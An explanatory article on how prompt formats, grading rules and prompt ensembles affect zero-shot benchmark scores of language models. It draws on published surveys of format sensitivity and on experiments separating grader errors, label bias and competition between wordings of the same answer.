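# Prompt ensembles and measured ability: how combining many prompt formats changes the zero-shot scores of language models

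## What a prompt format is and how a zero-shot score is made

In a prompt ensemble, researchers ask a language model (a program that has learned to predict text) the same question in several wordings or layouts, then use a rule to combine the outputs into a single answer. They do this partly to get more correct answers and partly to measure ability more reliably. Much of the published evidence on what language models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's benchmark score depends on how the questions are presented, and it can change greatly when only the wording changes.

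An ensemble can score higher than a single prompt for three reasons. One of the added wordings may have worked better than the original. Voting may have cancelled out errors that individual wordings produced. Or the scoring program may have missed correct answers under the original wording and recognized them under the others. Only the second is a benefit of combining prompts, and readers cannot distinguish it from the other two using a single headline score. Following one question from the dataset to the score makes the difference easier to see.

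### One question in three formats

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collects 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google. Each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph that a human annotator chose because it contains the answer. The annotator's "yes" or "no" is the label, the answer that counts as correct. For example, the label for "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" is "no" because, according to the paragraph, the ice hockey team reached the finals once, in 2016, and lost.

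To put this to a model, a program inserts the paragraph and the question into a prompt format, which is the text, layout and answer instructions that stay the same for every question in the test. Many papers call this a "template". Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, define a template as a function with variables, which becomes a prompt once text replaces the variables. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) uses an input template for the question and a target template for the answer. The format therefore includes whether the model should reply "no", "False" or "B", as well as how the question is worded.

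Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Me Anything*, sort common formats into three kinds. Here is a simple version of each for the hockey question, with square brackets where the program inserts text:

- True or False: *[paragraph] Question: [question] Output True or False.*
- Fill in the blank: *[paragraph] The correct answer to "[question]" is ___*
- Open question: *[paragraph] [question]*

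A model might correctly output "False" for the first, "no" for the second, and "They reached the finals in 2016 but lost" for the third. The last contains neither "yes" nor "no", so it has to be translated before a program can compare it with the label. Arora and colleagues had the same problem when they asked a model what a document was about. The model would output "journal" where the dataset's category was "written work", so they added another prompt to map one onto the other.

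Their own open questions also differ more from the original than the one above does. For example, the claim "John went to the park" becomes "Where did John go?", a question that can't be produced by inserting the claim into a fixed text. They had the model write the question first and answer it in a second step, so one "format" in their work is a short chain of prompts.

No dataset has a single natural format. The collection behind *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* has 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of nearly 12 each. Switching formats takes little work. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, which stores the format in a short configuration file. They switched a science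 test from one established format to another by editing two lines.

### Two ways to read an answer

Once the prompt is ready, the evaluator can get an answer either by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to candidate answers or by letting the model write and searching the text for an answer.

The first method uses the fact that a language model computes, at each step, a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Take a prompt x and a candidate answer y consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₘ. Biderman and colleagues give the log-probability of the candidate as a sum over its tokens:

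log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The program computes the probability of each candidate answer and takes the highest. Suppose that in the fill-in-the-blank format the model gives "no" a probability of 0.45 and "yes" 0.30. The program records "no". It would also record "no" if the two probabilities were 0.0045 and 0.0030 and the model would in practice have written something else. This method always produces an answer, which is useful with weak models, but it doesn't show whether the model would have given that answer if left to write freely.

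Summing log-probabilities penalizes longer candidates, because each extra token adds another negative number. A one-token answer with probability 0.2 has a log-probability of about −1.61. It beats a three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5, which totals −2.08, even though the longer answer is much more likely per token (−0.69). Evaluators therefore often divide the sum by the number of tokens or bytes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used the per-token figure for most tasks. For three datasets, it instead divided the answer's probability by the probability of the same answer after a bare "Answer:", which corrects for answers that are common whatever the question. It used this method for those datasets because it raised scores on development data, so the reading rule was tuned too.

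In the second method, the model generates text and a program applies an extraction rule to find an answer in it. The rule is usually a regular expression, a pattern that the program searches for. Schulhoff and colleagues note that such patterns usually take the first label in the text, but that the last may be better when the model reasons before answering. For the hockey question, an output such as "Reaching the finals might suggest yes, but they lost, so no" gives "yes" under a first-match rule and "no" under a last-match rule. Some evaluators use a second language model to extract the answer when outputs are too varied for patterns.

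A grader, which can be a rule or a model, then compares the extracted answer with the label to decide whether the output counts as correct. Its errors are hard to detect because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, a reader who has neither the extraction code nor the raw outputs cannot tell whether a model got the answer wrong or wrote it in an unexpected form. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes evaluation that does not depend on format as hard to achieve and rare.

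The choice between the two methods often depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, and may follow a question with another question. Probability comparison suits it because the method does not require the model to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions and suitable responses, so evaluators mostly let it write its answer, which is also closer to how people use it. Models that write out long reasoning before the answer also need this second method. The choice depends on access too, because many companies do not disclose their models' token probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of three-option mathematics questions, compares probabilities for models with public weights and reads generated text for closed ones. Differences between the two groups in such a comparison may come partly from the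 scoring method. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) varies the method itself, running each benchmark in several versions, including free text and a choice between candidate answers.

### From answers to a score

The last step is to average the verdicts. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, carried out the whole procedure on 200 BoolQ questions with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They sent each question in a separate request, with a prompt that restricted the form of the answer, and set the temperature (the randomness in the model's choice of tokens) to zero. They compared each response with the label, and the model got 90% right.

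About 62% of BoolQ's training questions have the answer "yes", so a program that always output "yes" would score about 62%, not 50%. The labels also contain mistakes. When three of BoolQ's authors rechecked 110 questions together, the original annotations agreed with their joint judgement 90% of the time. With only 200 questions, the random choice of questions gives the score a margin of about 4 points either way. None of this accounts for the effect of the prompt format, which was the same for all 200 questions. The averaging method can also change a score. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, has 57 subjects of unequal size, and Biderman and colleagues report that averaging over subjects instead of questions moves the result by several points.

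The 90% is a zero-shot score, meaning that the prompt contained no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, typically used 10 to 100, and it notes that zero-shot testing can be "unfairly hard" because even a person may not know what form of answer is expected without seeing one. In a zero-shot test, the format's wording has to convey both the task and the form of the reply, so the choice of format matters especially. Solved examples don't always raise the score. In the trial by Krazius and colleagues, 100 of them raised accuracy on elementary mathematics from 54.5% to 62.5%, while the BoolQ score went from 90% to 88.5%, a difference of three questions.

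### Combining several formats

In a prompt ensemble, one model answers the same question in several formats, and a rule combines the outputs into one answer. Arora and colleagues write the formats as a list of prompts p₁, …, pₘ and call the rule an aggregator. The simplest aggregator is the majority vote, which counts each format equally and picks the most common answer. Probability averaging takes the probability the model gives each candidate answer, averages it across formats, and picks the candidate with the highest average. The two methods can the give different answers. If three formats give "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, with the rest on "no", the majority vote picks "yes" by two to one, but probability averaging picks "no" because the average for "yes" is only 0.38.

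Learned weighting gives some formats more influence than others. *ELPO* (2025), for example, weights each prompt's vote by how well that prompt has performed. The weights can come from labelled questions or from weak supervision, which estimates each format's accuracy without labels, based on where the formats' answers agree and disagree.

Two other procedures are also called ensembles, but neither is a prompt ensemble in the sense used here. The first repeats a single prompt. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the best-known version, in which the model writes several different lines of reasoning for the same prompt and the most common final answer is taken as the answer. Schulhoff and colleagues list this under ensembling, together with methods that vary the prompt. But repetition only averages out the randomness in the model's sampling.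 If a format biases the model towards "True", it biases every sample the same way, and at temperature zero the samples should be nearly identical anyway. The second procedure combines different models, so the joint score no longer measures any one of them. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026) uses both procedures, taking a vote over five runs of each model and prompt pair and separately building ensembles across models.

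### Four accuracies from the same answers

Testing a model in several formats produces a grid of right and wrong answers, which can be reduced to one number in at least four ways. Average-format accuracy is the mean accuracy across the formats. Best-format accuracy is the accuracy of the highest-scoring format. Ensemble accuracy is the accuracy of the answers after they are combined across formats, here by majority vote. Any-format accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one format; many papers call it the "oracle" score.

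The invented results below are for two models, X and Y, on five yes/no questions in three formats, A, B and C. A tick marks a correct answer.

| Question | X, format A | X, format B | X, format C | X, vote | Y, format A | Y, format B | Y, format C | Y, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
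| 4 | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5 | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – |
| Accuracy | 80% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Model X has an average-format accuracy of 47%, a best-format accuracy of 80%, an ensemble accuracy of 20% and an any-format accuracy of 100%. The figures for model Y are 60%, 60%, 80% and 80%. Y is better on average-format and ensemble accuracy, while X is better on best-format and any-format accuracy. The ensemble vote scores higher than Y's best format but lower than X's average. This difference depends on how each model's errors are spread across the questions.

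The average estimates the score someone would get by picking one of these formats at random. The best format's score shows what careful prompting can achieve, but finding that format takes labelled questions, and choosing it on the test questions themselves inflates the score. Any-format accuracy requires knowing the right answer to every question in advance, and on yes/no questions it is close to meaningless as a measure of ability, because a separate coin toss for each of three formats would score 87.5%. The vote needs no labels, so someone could use it on new questions.

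Real results show the same kind of differences, though smaller. Arora and colleagues ran GPT-J-6B, a small open model, with three to six of their prompt chains per task (these include solved examples, so the scores are not zero-shot). On BoolQ, the chains averaged 64.9%, their vote scored 65.9%, and the chain chosen for doing best on labelled data scored 68.3%. On RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the average was 61.4%, the vote 66.0% and the chosen chain only 62.0%. Unreadable outputs can widen such gaps. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the average was 58.3% and the vote 85.0%, but some chains often returned no valid answer. An unreadable output lowers the average, but in a vote the other chains can still supply an answer. The chosen chain alone scored 82.0%, so most of the apparent gain was available without combining chains.

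The invented table can also show how a faulty grader changes scores. Suppose model X answered questions 2, 3 and 4 correctly in format B, but a first-match rule extracted the wrong answers from its output. Fixing the rule raises X's accuracy in format B from 20% to 80%, its average from 47% to 67% and its vote from 20% to 80%. X now leads Y on the average and ties with it on the vote, though both models' outputs are unchanged.

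## Surveys: how far scores and rankings move when only the format changes

In the invented results above, model X beats model Y in format A and loses to it in formats B and C. Since 2023, several research groups have measured how often real models swap ranks like this. They run a benchmark many times, each time in a different format, and compare the scores without combining any answers. Early surveys found very large effects in models that are now old. Surveys from 2026 find that the strongest models are mostly steadier, and that some of the largest remaining losses come from damaged text.

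### Punctuation, spacing and capitals

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied formatting changes so small that papers rarely report them. They wrote a grammar that varies the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the separator after each label, the spacing between fields, and the numbering style for answer options, while keeping the labels' wording the same. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten equivalent formats and calculated the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst.

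The median spread was 7.5 points. The best-known figure is a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In one task, sorting short passages by the kind of stereotype in them, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. These were few-shot tests, with one or five solved examples in the prompt, so the numbers don't carry over directly to zero-shot scores. But the spreads were large even though the examples showed the models what an answer should look like.

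The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so it tends to grow as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from ten formats to twenty would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. When they searched 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, and LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17 and a maximum of 88. The two models' figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers read GPT-3.5's answers from its text and LLaMA's from its probabilities. When answers were read from text, 24% of single small edits changed accuracy by 5 points or more, compared with 11% when they were read from probabilities.

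Changing the format also changed how models ranked. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

### Rewording the instructions

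In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) changed the wording of prompts and collected more than 6.5 million answers from 20 models on 39 tasks. The tasks came from LMENTRY, a set of very simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter; BIG-bench Hard, where earlier models had scored below the average person; and BIG-bench Lite, which covers a mixture of subjects.

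For the first two collections, GPT-3.5 wrote new instructions by rephrasing the original, by describing the task and then writing instructions from the description, or by doing the same work in three separate calls. One of the researchers read all 5,044 results and kept the 4,395 that made sense and still fitted the task. A second person checked 375 of them, and both accepted more than 85%. Leaving the faulty instructions in hardly changed how the models ranked on average or best scores. For BIG-bench Lite, the team used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written by hand after the models were trained, so the models could not have learned them during training.

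To find out whether different instructions agreed about which models were better, Mizrahi and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's W. Each of m formats ranks the n models by score, and Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over all the formats. If the formats agree, the best model has a very low sum and the worst a very high one. If they disagree, the sums bunch together around their mean, R̄. W measures how far apart the sums are, on a scale from 0 to 1:

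W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Suppose three formats rank three models. If all of them give the order A, B, C, the rank sums are 3, 6 and 9, and W is 1. If one format gives B, C, A instead, the sums are 5, 5 and 8, and W falls to 0.33. With many formats, W nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of formats.

Across the 39 tasks, W ranged from .271, for writing a word without a given letter, to .913, for a logical deduction task. Only five tasks were above .85. All ten LMENTRY tasks were at .54 or below, and all 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks were above .62. These results don't show that harder tasks give steadier rankings, because the BIG-bench Hard prompts also contained an example of the expected answer format, and the team ran only the 11 largest open models on them.

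A related statistic, Kendall's τ, compares two formats at a time. It is 1 if every pair of models ranks in the same order under both formats and −1 if every pair ranks in the opposite order. On 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written instructions, at least one pair of instructions had a negative τ. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first with one instruction and ninth with another. These are worst cases, though. Two hundred instructions make 19,900 pairs, and with 100 questions per instruction, some pairs will disagree by chance. W is a better guide to the risk of picking a single instruction for a benchmark.

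Some of the edits that moved scores were tiny. Changing "Write a word that excludes the letter" to "Write a word that lacks the letter" raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, an open Google model, from 19% to 81%. The same edit lowered the accuracy of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%. The accuracies for this task all match multiples of 1/26, so each was probably measured on only 26 questions, one per letter. Even with so few questions, Flan-T5-XL's increase from 5 right answers to 21 is far more than chance would produce.

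On a rhyming task, the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 3% to 78% when "What is the word that rhymes with" became "What is a word that rhymes with". The question offered two words to choose from, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A score of 3% suggests the model was giving answers in a form the grader didn't accept.

### When the standard format scores too high

A single prompt format can overstate a model's ability as well as hide it, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that overstatement was common. They ran four OpenAI models on the ten LMENTRY tasks, and the benchmark's original instructions scored higher than the average rewording in 29 of 40 cases (72.5%). For davinci, the oldest of the four, the original instructions scored 21 points higher on average. Someone who wrote their own instruction for one of these tasks would usually have got a lower score than the original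 instructions gave.

However, the original instructions were rarely the best ones. With the best rewording for each task, text-davinci-002 scored above 90% on eight of the ten tasks. These scores are probably a little too high, because the team chose the best rewordings partly on the same questions they used to score them. On one LMENTRY task, Flan-T5-XXL's score with the original instructions was almost four standard deviations below its average across the rewordings.

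*One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Each had at most 0.6 billion parameters. The default prompt overstated the quality of some models and understated that of others. By choosing from about 40 prompts per task, an evaluator could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the default prompt.

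### Brittlebench and the newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, repeated this kind of survey with newer models. They first posted the work in March 2026 and revised it in October. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, mainly on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Their changes to the prompt fall into four groups:

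- **Word-level changes:** typos, deleted small words, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Additions:** a persona, an emotional phrase or a restatement of the question.
- **Paraphrases:** new wordings of each question, written by GPT-4o.

Padding, personas and emotional phrases are changes of format in the strict sense. The other changes alter the question itself.

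The team also wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from the questions. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, let D stand for the question, and let P stand for the version of the prompt. The total variance then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part is task difficulty, where a model gets some questions right more often than others whatever the prompt. The second is prompt sensitivity, where it gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. A model that averages 50% might get the same half of the questions right in every version, in which case all the variance is task difficulty. It might instead get every question right in exactly half of the versions, and then all the variance is prompt sensitivity. The average score is the same in both cases, so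 a normal benchmark result can't distinguish them. For the invented models X and Y, prompt sensitivity would account for 71% and 56% of the variance.

The prompt's share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so any randomness between runs counts as prompt sensitivity. The shares also depend on which changes the team included. Harsher typos would have produced a larger share from the same models, so the figures are not estimates of format sensitivity alone.

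### Damaged text and harmless changes

The default typo setting in *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelled. A model judge and human annotators agreed that the text nearly always kept the necessary information, but a person would also find it harder to read, so a model that loses a few points on it isn't necessarily reacting to an arbitrary change. The table compares typos with three changes that leave the words intact or reword them cleanly. It gives the change in zero-shot accuracy, in points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

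| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks at both ends | Line breaks at both ends | Changed sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −16.5 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
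| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | −3.3 | +1.8 |

Typos lowered every model's score. The seemingly harmless changes barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, but a few quotation marks could still sharply lower the scores of the smaller open models. The quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score to 21.9%, about what guessing would give.

GPT-5 was the exception, losing 4 to 6 points with clean paraphrases that hardly affected Claude, and 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation. These edits are very different but caused similar losses, so wording may not be the cause. The team ran GPT-5 only once per version, with minimal reasoning, and the uncertainty range for its worst paraphrase loss is 0.7 to 12.4 points.

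Damage to a prompt can also lower a score for reasons that have little to do with understanding. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1%. Models copied the broken spacing into their code, which then failed to run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding alone cut the same model's score from 65% to 20%, but the team saw no obvious corruption of the output.

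With typos, deleted words and extra spaces in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning before answering and 2.8 points when it did not.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found much less sensitivity in models that reason at length. He gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three very different prompts: the bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with only one letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and its scores, like Claude Opus 4's, were statistically equivalent to within 2 points. The strongest models were so close to full marks that a prompt had little room to make a difference. Two small models, which scored around 60%, also showed no significant effect,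 but their results were too noisy to establish equivalence.

A short test can exaggerate format effects. On a separate set of 77 questions, one of those small models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 53% with the bare question and 70% with the one-letter instruction, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, its three scores were within 1.5 points of each other.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, also link good performance to stability. They wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and found that instructions with higher average scores had less variation in score between variants. This is partly because an average near the top of a 100-point scale leaves little room for variation. Their variants also mixed ordinary rewording with typos, irrelevant background and added vagueness, and a second model did all the scoring.

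### Which models change places

In *Brittlebench*, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though one swap between neighbours is enough to count. Rank correlations with the original zero-shot ranking show how much the order changed. The correlation was .63 after padding with line breaks, .82 after adding typos, and .84 to .89 after the three kinds of paraphrase. Typos lowered every model's score by several points but disturbed the order less than line breaks did, since a change alters the ranking when it hurts some models more than others.

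Whether a format change reorders a ranking depends as much on the gap between models as on how far scores move. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compares small language models on a programming test, with the test's usual markers around the code and with plain code formatting. Scores moved by up to 6 points, and more in smaller models, but the overall comparison stayed much the same. *FormInv* (2026) covers models with closer results, and their order depended on the type of rewording. GPT-4o tied for first place among nine models when the rewording changed the order of a comparison, but came seventh when it spelled out a definition. Across pairs of rewording types, Kendall's τ between the model rankings ranged from 0.00 to 0.91. The lowest values involve sets of only 24 and 26 questions, and the paper advises caution about them.

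The same problem appears in tests that combine images and text. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tried 48 ways of labelling and separating answer options, while controlling for the order of the options. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV ranked second-lowest of seven models in one format and first in another, and its score differed by nearly 50 points between the two. Newer models varied less. On another dataset, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% and GPT-5.2-nano between 57.2% and 61.4%, so the larger model scored higher in all 48 formats.

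A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. In *CombEval* (2026), a set of counting problems, rewording left every model's accuracy about the same. But for three of the less capable models, including GPT-5.1, the share of problems solved in both wordings was clearly lower than the accuracy in either one, because they solved some problems only in the original wording and others only in the new one. The strongest models were more consistent.

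### Whether the best format stays the best

If some formats are better than others, an evaluator can test several and keep the best one. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the same prompt stays best when the test questions change. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU, and ran them zero-shot on three small open models. They repeated each comparison with five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions, using the same sample for all 20 prompts.

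With 200 questions, the overall order of the prompts was fairly stable. The average rank correlation between two samples was between .60 and .91, depending on the model and benchmark. The top-ranked prompt was much less stable. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the correlation was .88, but two samples agreed on the best prompt in only 2 of 10 comparisons. On MMLU, each of the five samples had a different best prompt for the same model. Bad prompts reliably ranked near the bottom, but the good ones scored so close together that their order depended on which questions were sampled. GSM8K gave more stable rankings for two of the models, and MMLU did for the third.

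Du and colleagues also tried a more cautious way to choose a prompt. They took each prompt's average score, subtracted a penalty that grows with the variation between samples, and tested the chosen prompt on a sample they had held back. In 18 comparisons with choosing the highest average, the cautious rule did better in six, worse in four and the same in eight. Its largest gain, from 22.8% to 31.2%, came with samples of only 50 questions. Larger samples help more reliably, but even 200 questions were too few to settle which prompt was best.

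### Why surveys cannot settle the case for ensembles

Surveys show that scores change, but usually not why. When a prompt edit lowers a model's score from 78% to 3%, the model may have misread the task, lost the ability to do it under that wording, or written correct answers that the grader missed. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and telling them apart requires experiments that change the wording, the model and the grader separately.

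The size of the spread also does not predict whether combining formats would help. Suppose three formats each score 60% on a set of yes/no questions, so the spread is zero. A majority vote could score anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how their errors overlap. Predicting the vote's score requires each format's answers to the individual questions, which a table with one score per format leaves out.

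## Experiments on causes: the model, the wording and the grader

A prompt format can hide an ability by causing the grader to miss right answers or by pushing the model towards one label whatever the question. The model may also prefer a wording of the right answer that isn't among the candidates. Researchers have ways to test for each of these causes. Some answers still change with the format even after correcting for them, and those answers matter most for voting.

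### Right answers that the grader misses

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much format sensitivity comes from grading. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 formats for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were smaller commercial models from OpenAI and Google. They scored the answers with each benchmark's usual method, where it had one, and then had a language model, known as a judge, compare each written answer with the label.

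On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the usual method ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 formats, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings also became more consistent across formats. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of formats, with the same models in both columns.

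| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Some disagreement remained even with the judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four open models still depended a good deal on the prompt format.

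On the three multiple-choice benchmarks (the first three rows), the usual method compared the probabilities of the answer options, while the judge assessed the text the model wrote. Switching to the judge therefore changed how answers were read as well as the grader. Several of the 12 formats ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B". A model that follows this format starts with "I", so the probability of "B" as the next token poorly indicates which option it chose.

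*My Answer is C* (2024) measured this mismatch. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written answer on 51.4% of MMLU questions. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when graded on the text and 34.9% when graded on the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) found a larger gap for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, 50.8% against 30.2%, and almost none for a Mistral model. However, the few-shot tests by Sclar and colleagues showed that reading the text isn't always steadier.

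The effect of the grading rule is clearer on Hua and colleagues' open-answer benchmarks, because the rule and the judge both grade the model's text. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the usual rule counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the label is "50 years". On MATH, the rule simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal. Its scores were as steady as the judge's, so a good rule can be enough when answers have a standard form.

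Older models' scores also varied less across formats when the judge graded them. Llama-2-7B-Chat's average score rose from 37% to 56%, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2. Better models therefore can't fully explain the steadier scores.

### A pull towards one label

A fair grader doesn't help if the format makes the model give the same answer to almost everything. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied this in GPT-3, mostly with few-shot prompts. In one task, a small version of GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative after seeing four solved examples. Just reordering the examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

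"Calibrate Before Use" traced the variation to three biases. GPT-3 too often predicted labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. On a task with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This last bias does not depend on examples, and in zero-shot tests GPT-3 also tended to predict labels with common names.

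With one of the review prompts, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability above 50% of being positive. Moving the cut-off from 50% to 68% produced an accuracy of 94%. The model's probabilities separated the two kinds of review well, but the prompt shifted them all toward positive.

Finding that cut-off takes labelled reviews, so Zhao and colleagues devised a correction that needs none. They replaced the review with "N/A", which gives no reason to prefer either label, and recorded the model's probabilities. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A" and chose the label with the highest result:

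chosen label = the y with the largest p(y | prompt, review) / p(y | prompt, "N/A")

With one prompt, the model gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Contextual calibration corrects for this bias by dividing each label's probability by the probability that label got for "N/A". If a real review gets 60% positive, the positive label scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and the negative label 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "negative". This method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and reduced the variation between prompts.

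*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) found a similar bias in a much newer model, GPT-5.4. One task in LegalBench, a collection of legal-reasoning tasks, asks whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. With LegalBench's standard prompt, which includes five or six solved examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, although only about half the clauses contained such a promise. Its accuracy was 53.9%. Two Claude models scored above 96% with the same prompt.

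Simpson and colleagues then removed the examples and gave GPT-5.4 a simpler, zero-shot prompt containing only the rule, the clause and a request to answer yes or no. The share of "yes" answers fell to 45.5%, and accuracy on the same 154 clauses rose to 92.9%, so the standard prompt had understated the model's ability. The researchers work for a company that sells a rival system, but this finding weakens their case because it cuts that system's lead on the task from 43.5 points to 4.5.

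GPT-5.4 leaned towards "yes" on four other LegalBench tasks, where it scored between 36% and 67%. Simpson and colleagues retested only the one task, so it isn't known whether the simpler prompt would have fixed the other four, or what in the examples caused the bias.

### Competition between wordings of the same answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described a third way that an ability can be hidden, which arises when evaluators compare the probabilities of candidate answers. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so much of it may go to "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are good answers but aren't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" gets little probability because it is a rare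 phrase, so a wrong but common option such as "Cup" can score higher.

Their correction resembles the one that the GPT-3 paper used on three datasets, but replaces the bare "Answer:" with a short, general phrase from the same kind of task:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | general phrase)

For this dataset, the general phrase is "? the answer is:". As an invented example, suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the phrase, while "Cup" has 0.01 and 0.001. "Cup" has the higher probability after the question, but it is only 10 times as likely there as after the phrase. "Whirlpool bath" is 200 times as likely, so it is the chosen answer.

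With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenbookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. The standard adjustment at the time, dividing by length, gave 43.8%. But length adjustment did better on HellaSwag, where models choose how a passage continues, scoring 77.2% compared with 53.5% for the correction. Some of the difference between scoring methods must therefore have other causes.

To isolate the effect of competing wordings, Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, the test of cause and effect. The usual method compares the probabilities of two options after a premise such as "The bar closed because". They reversed the order and compared the probability of the same premise after each option. The scored words were now identical, so neither option could score lower for being a rarer phrase, and all the scoring methods performed well.

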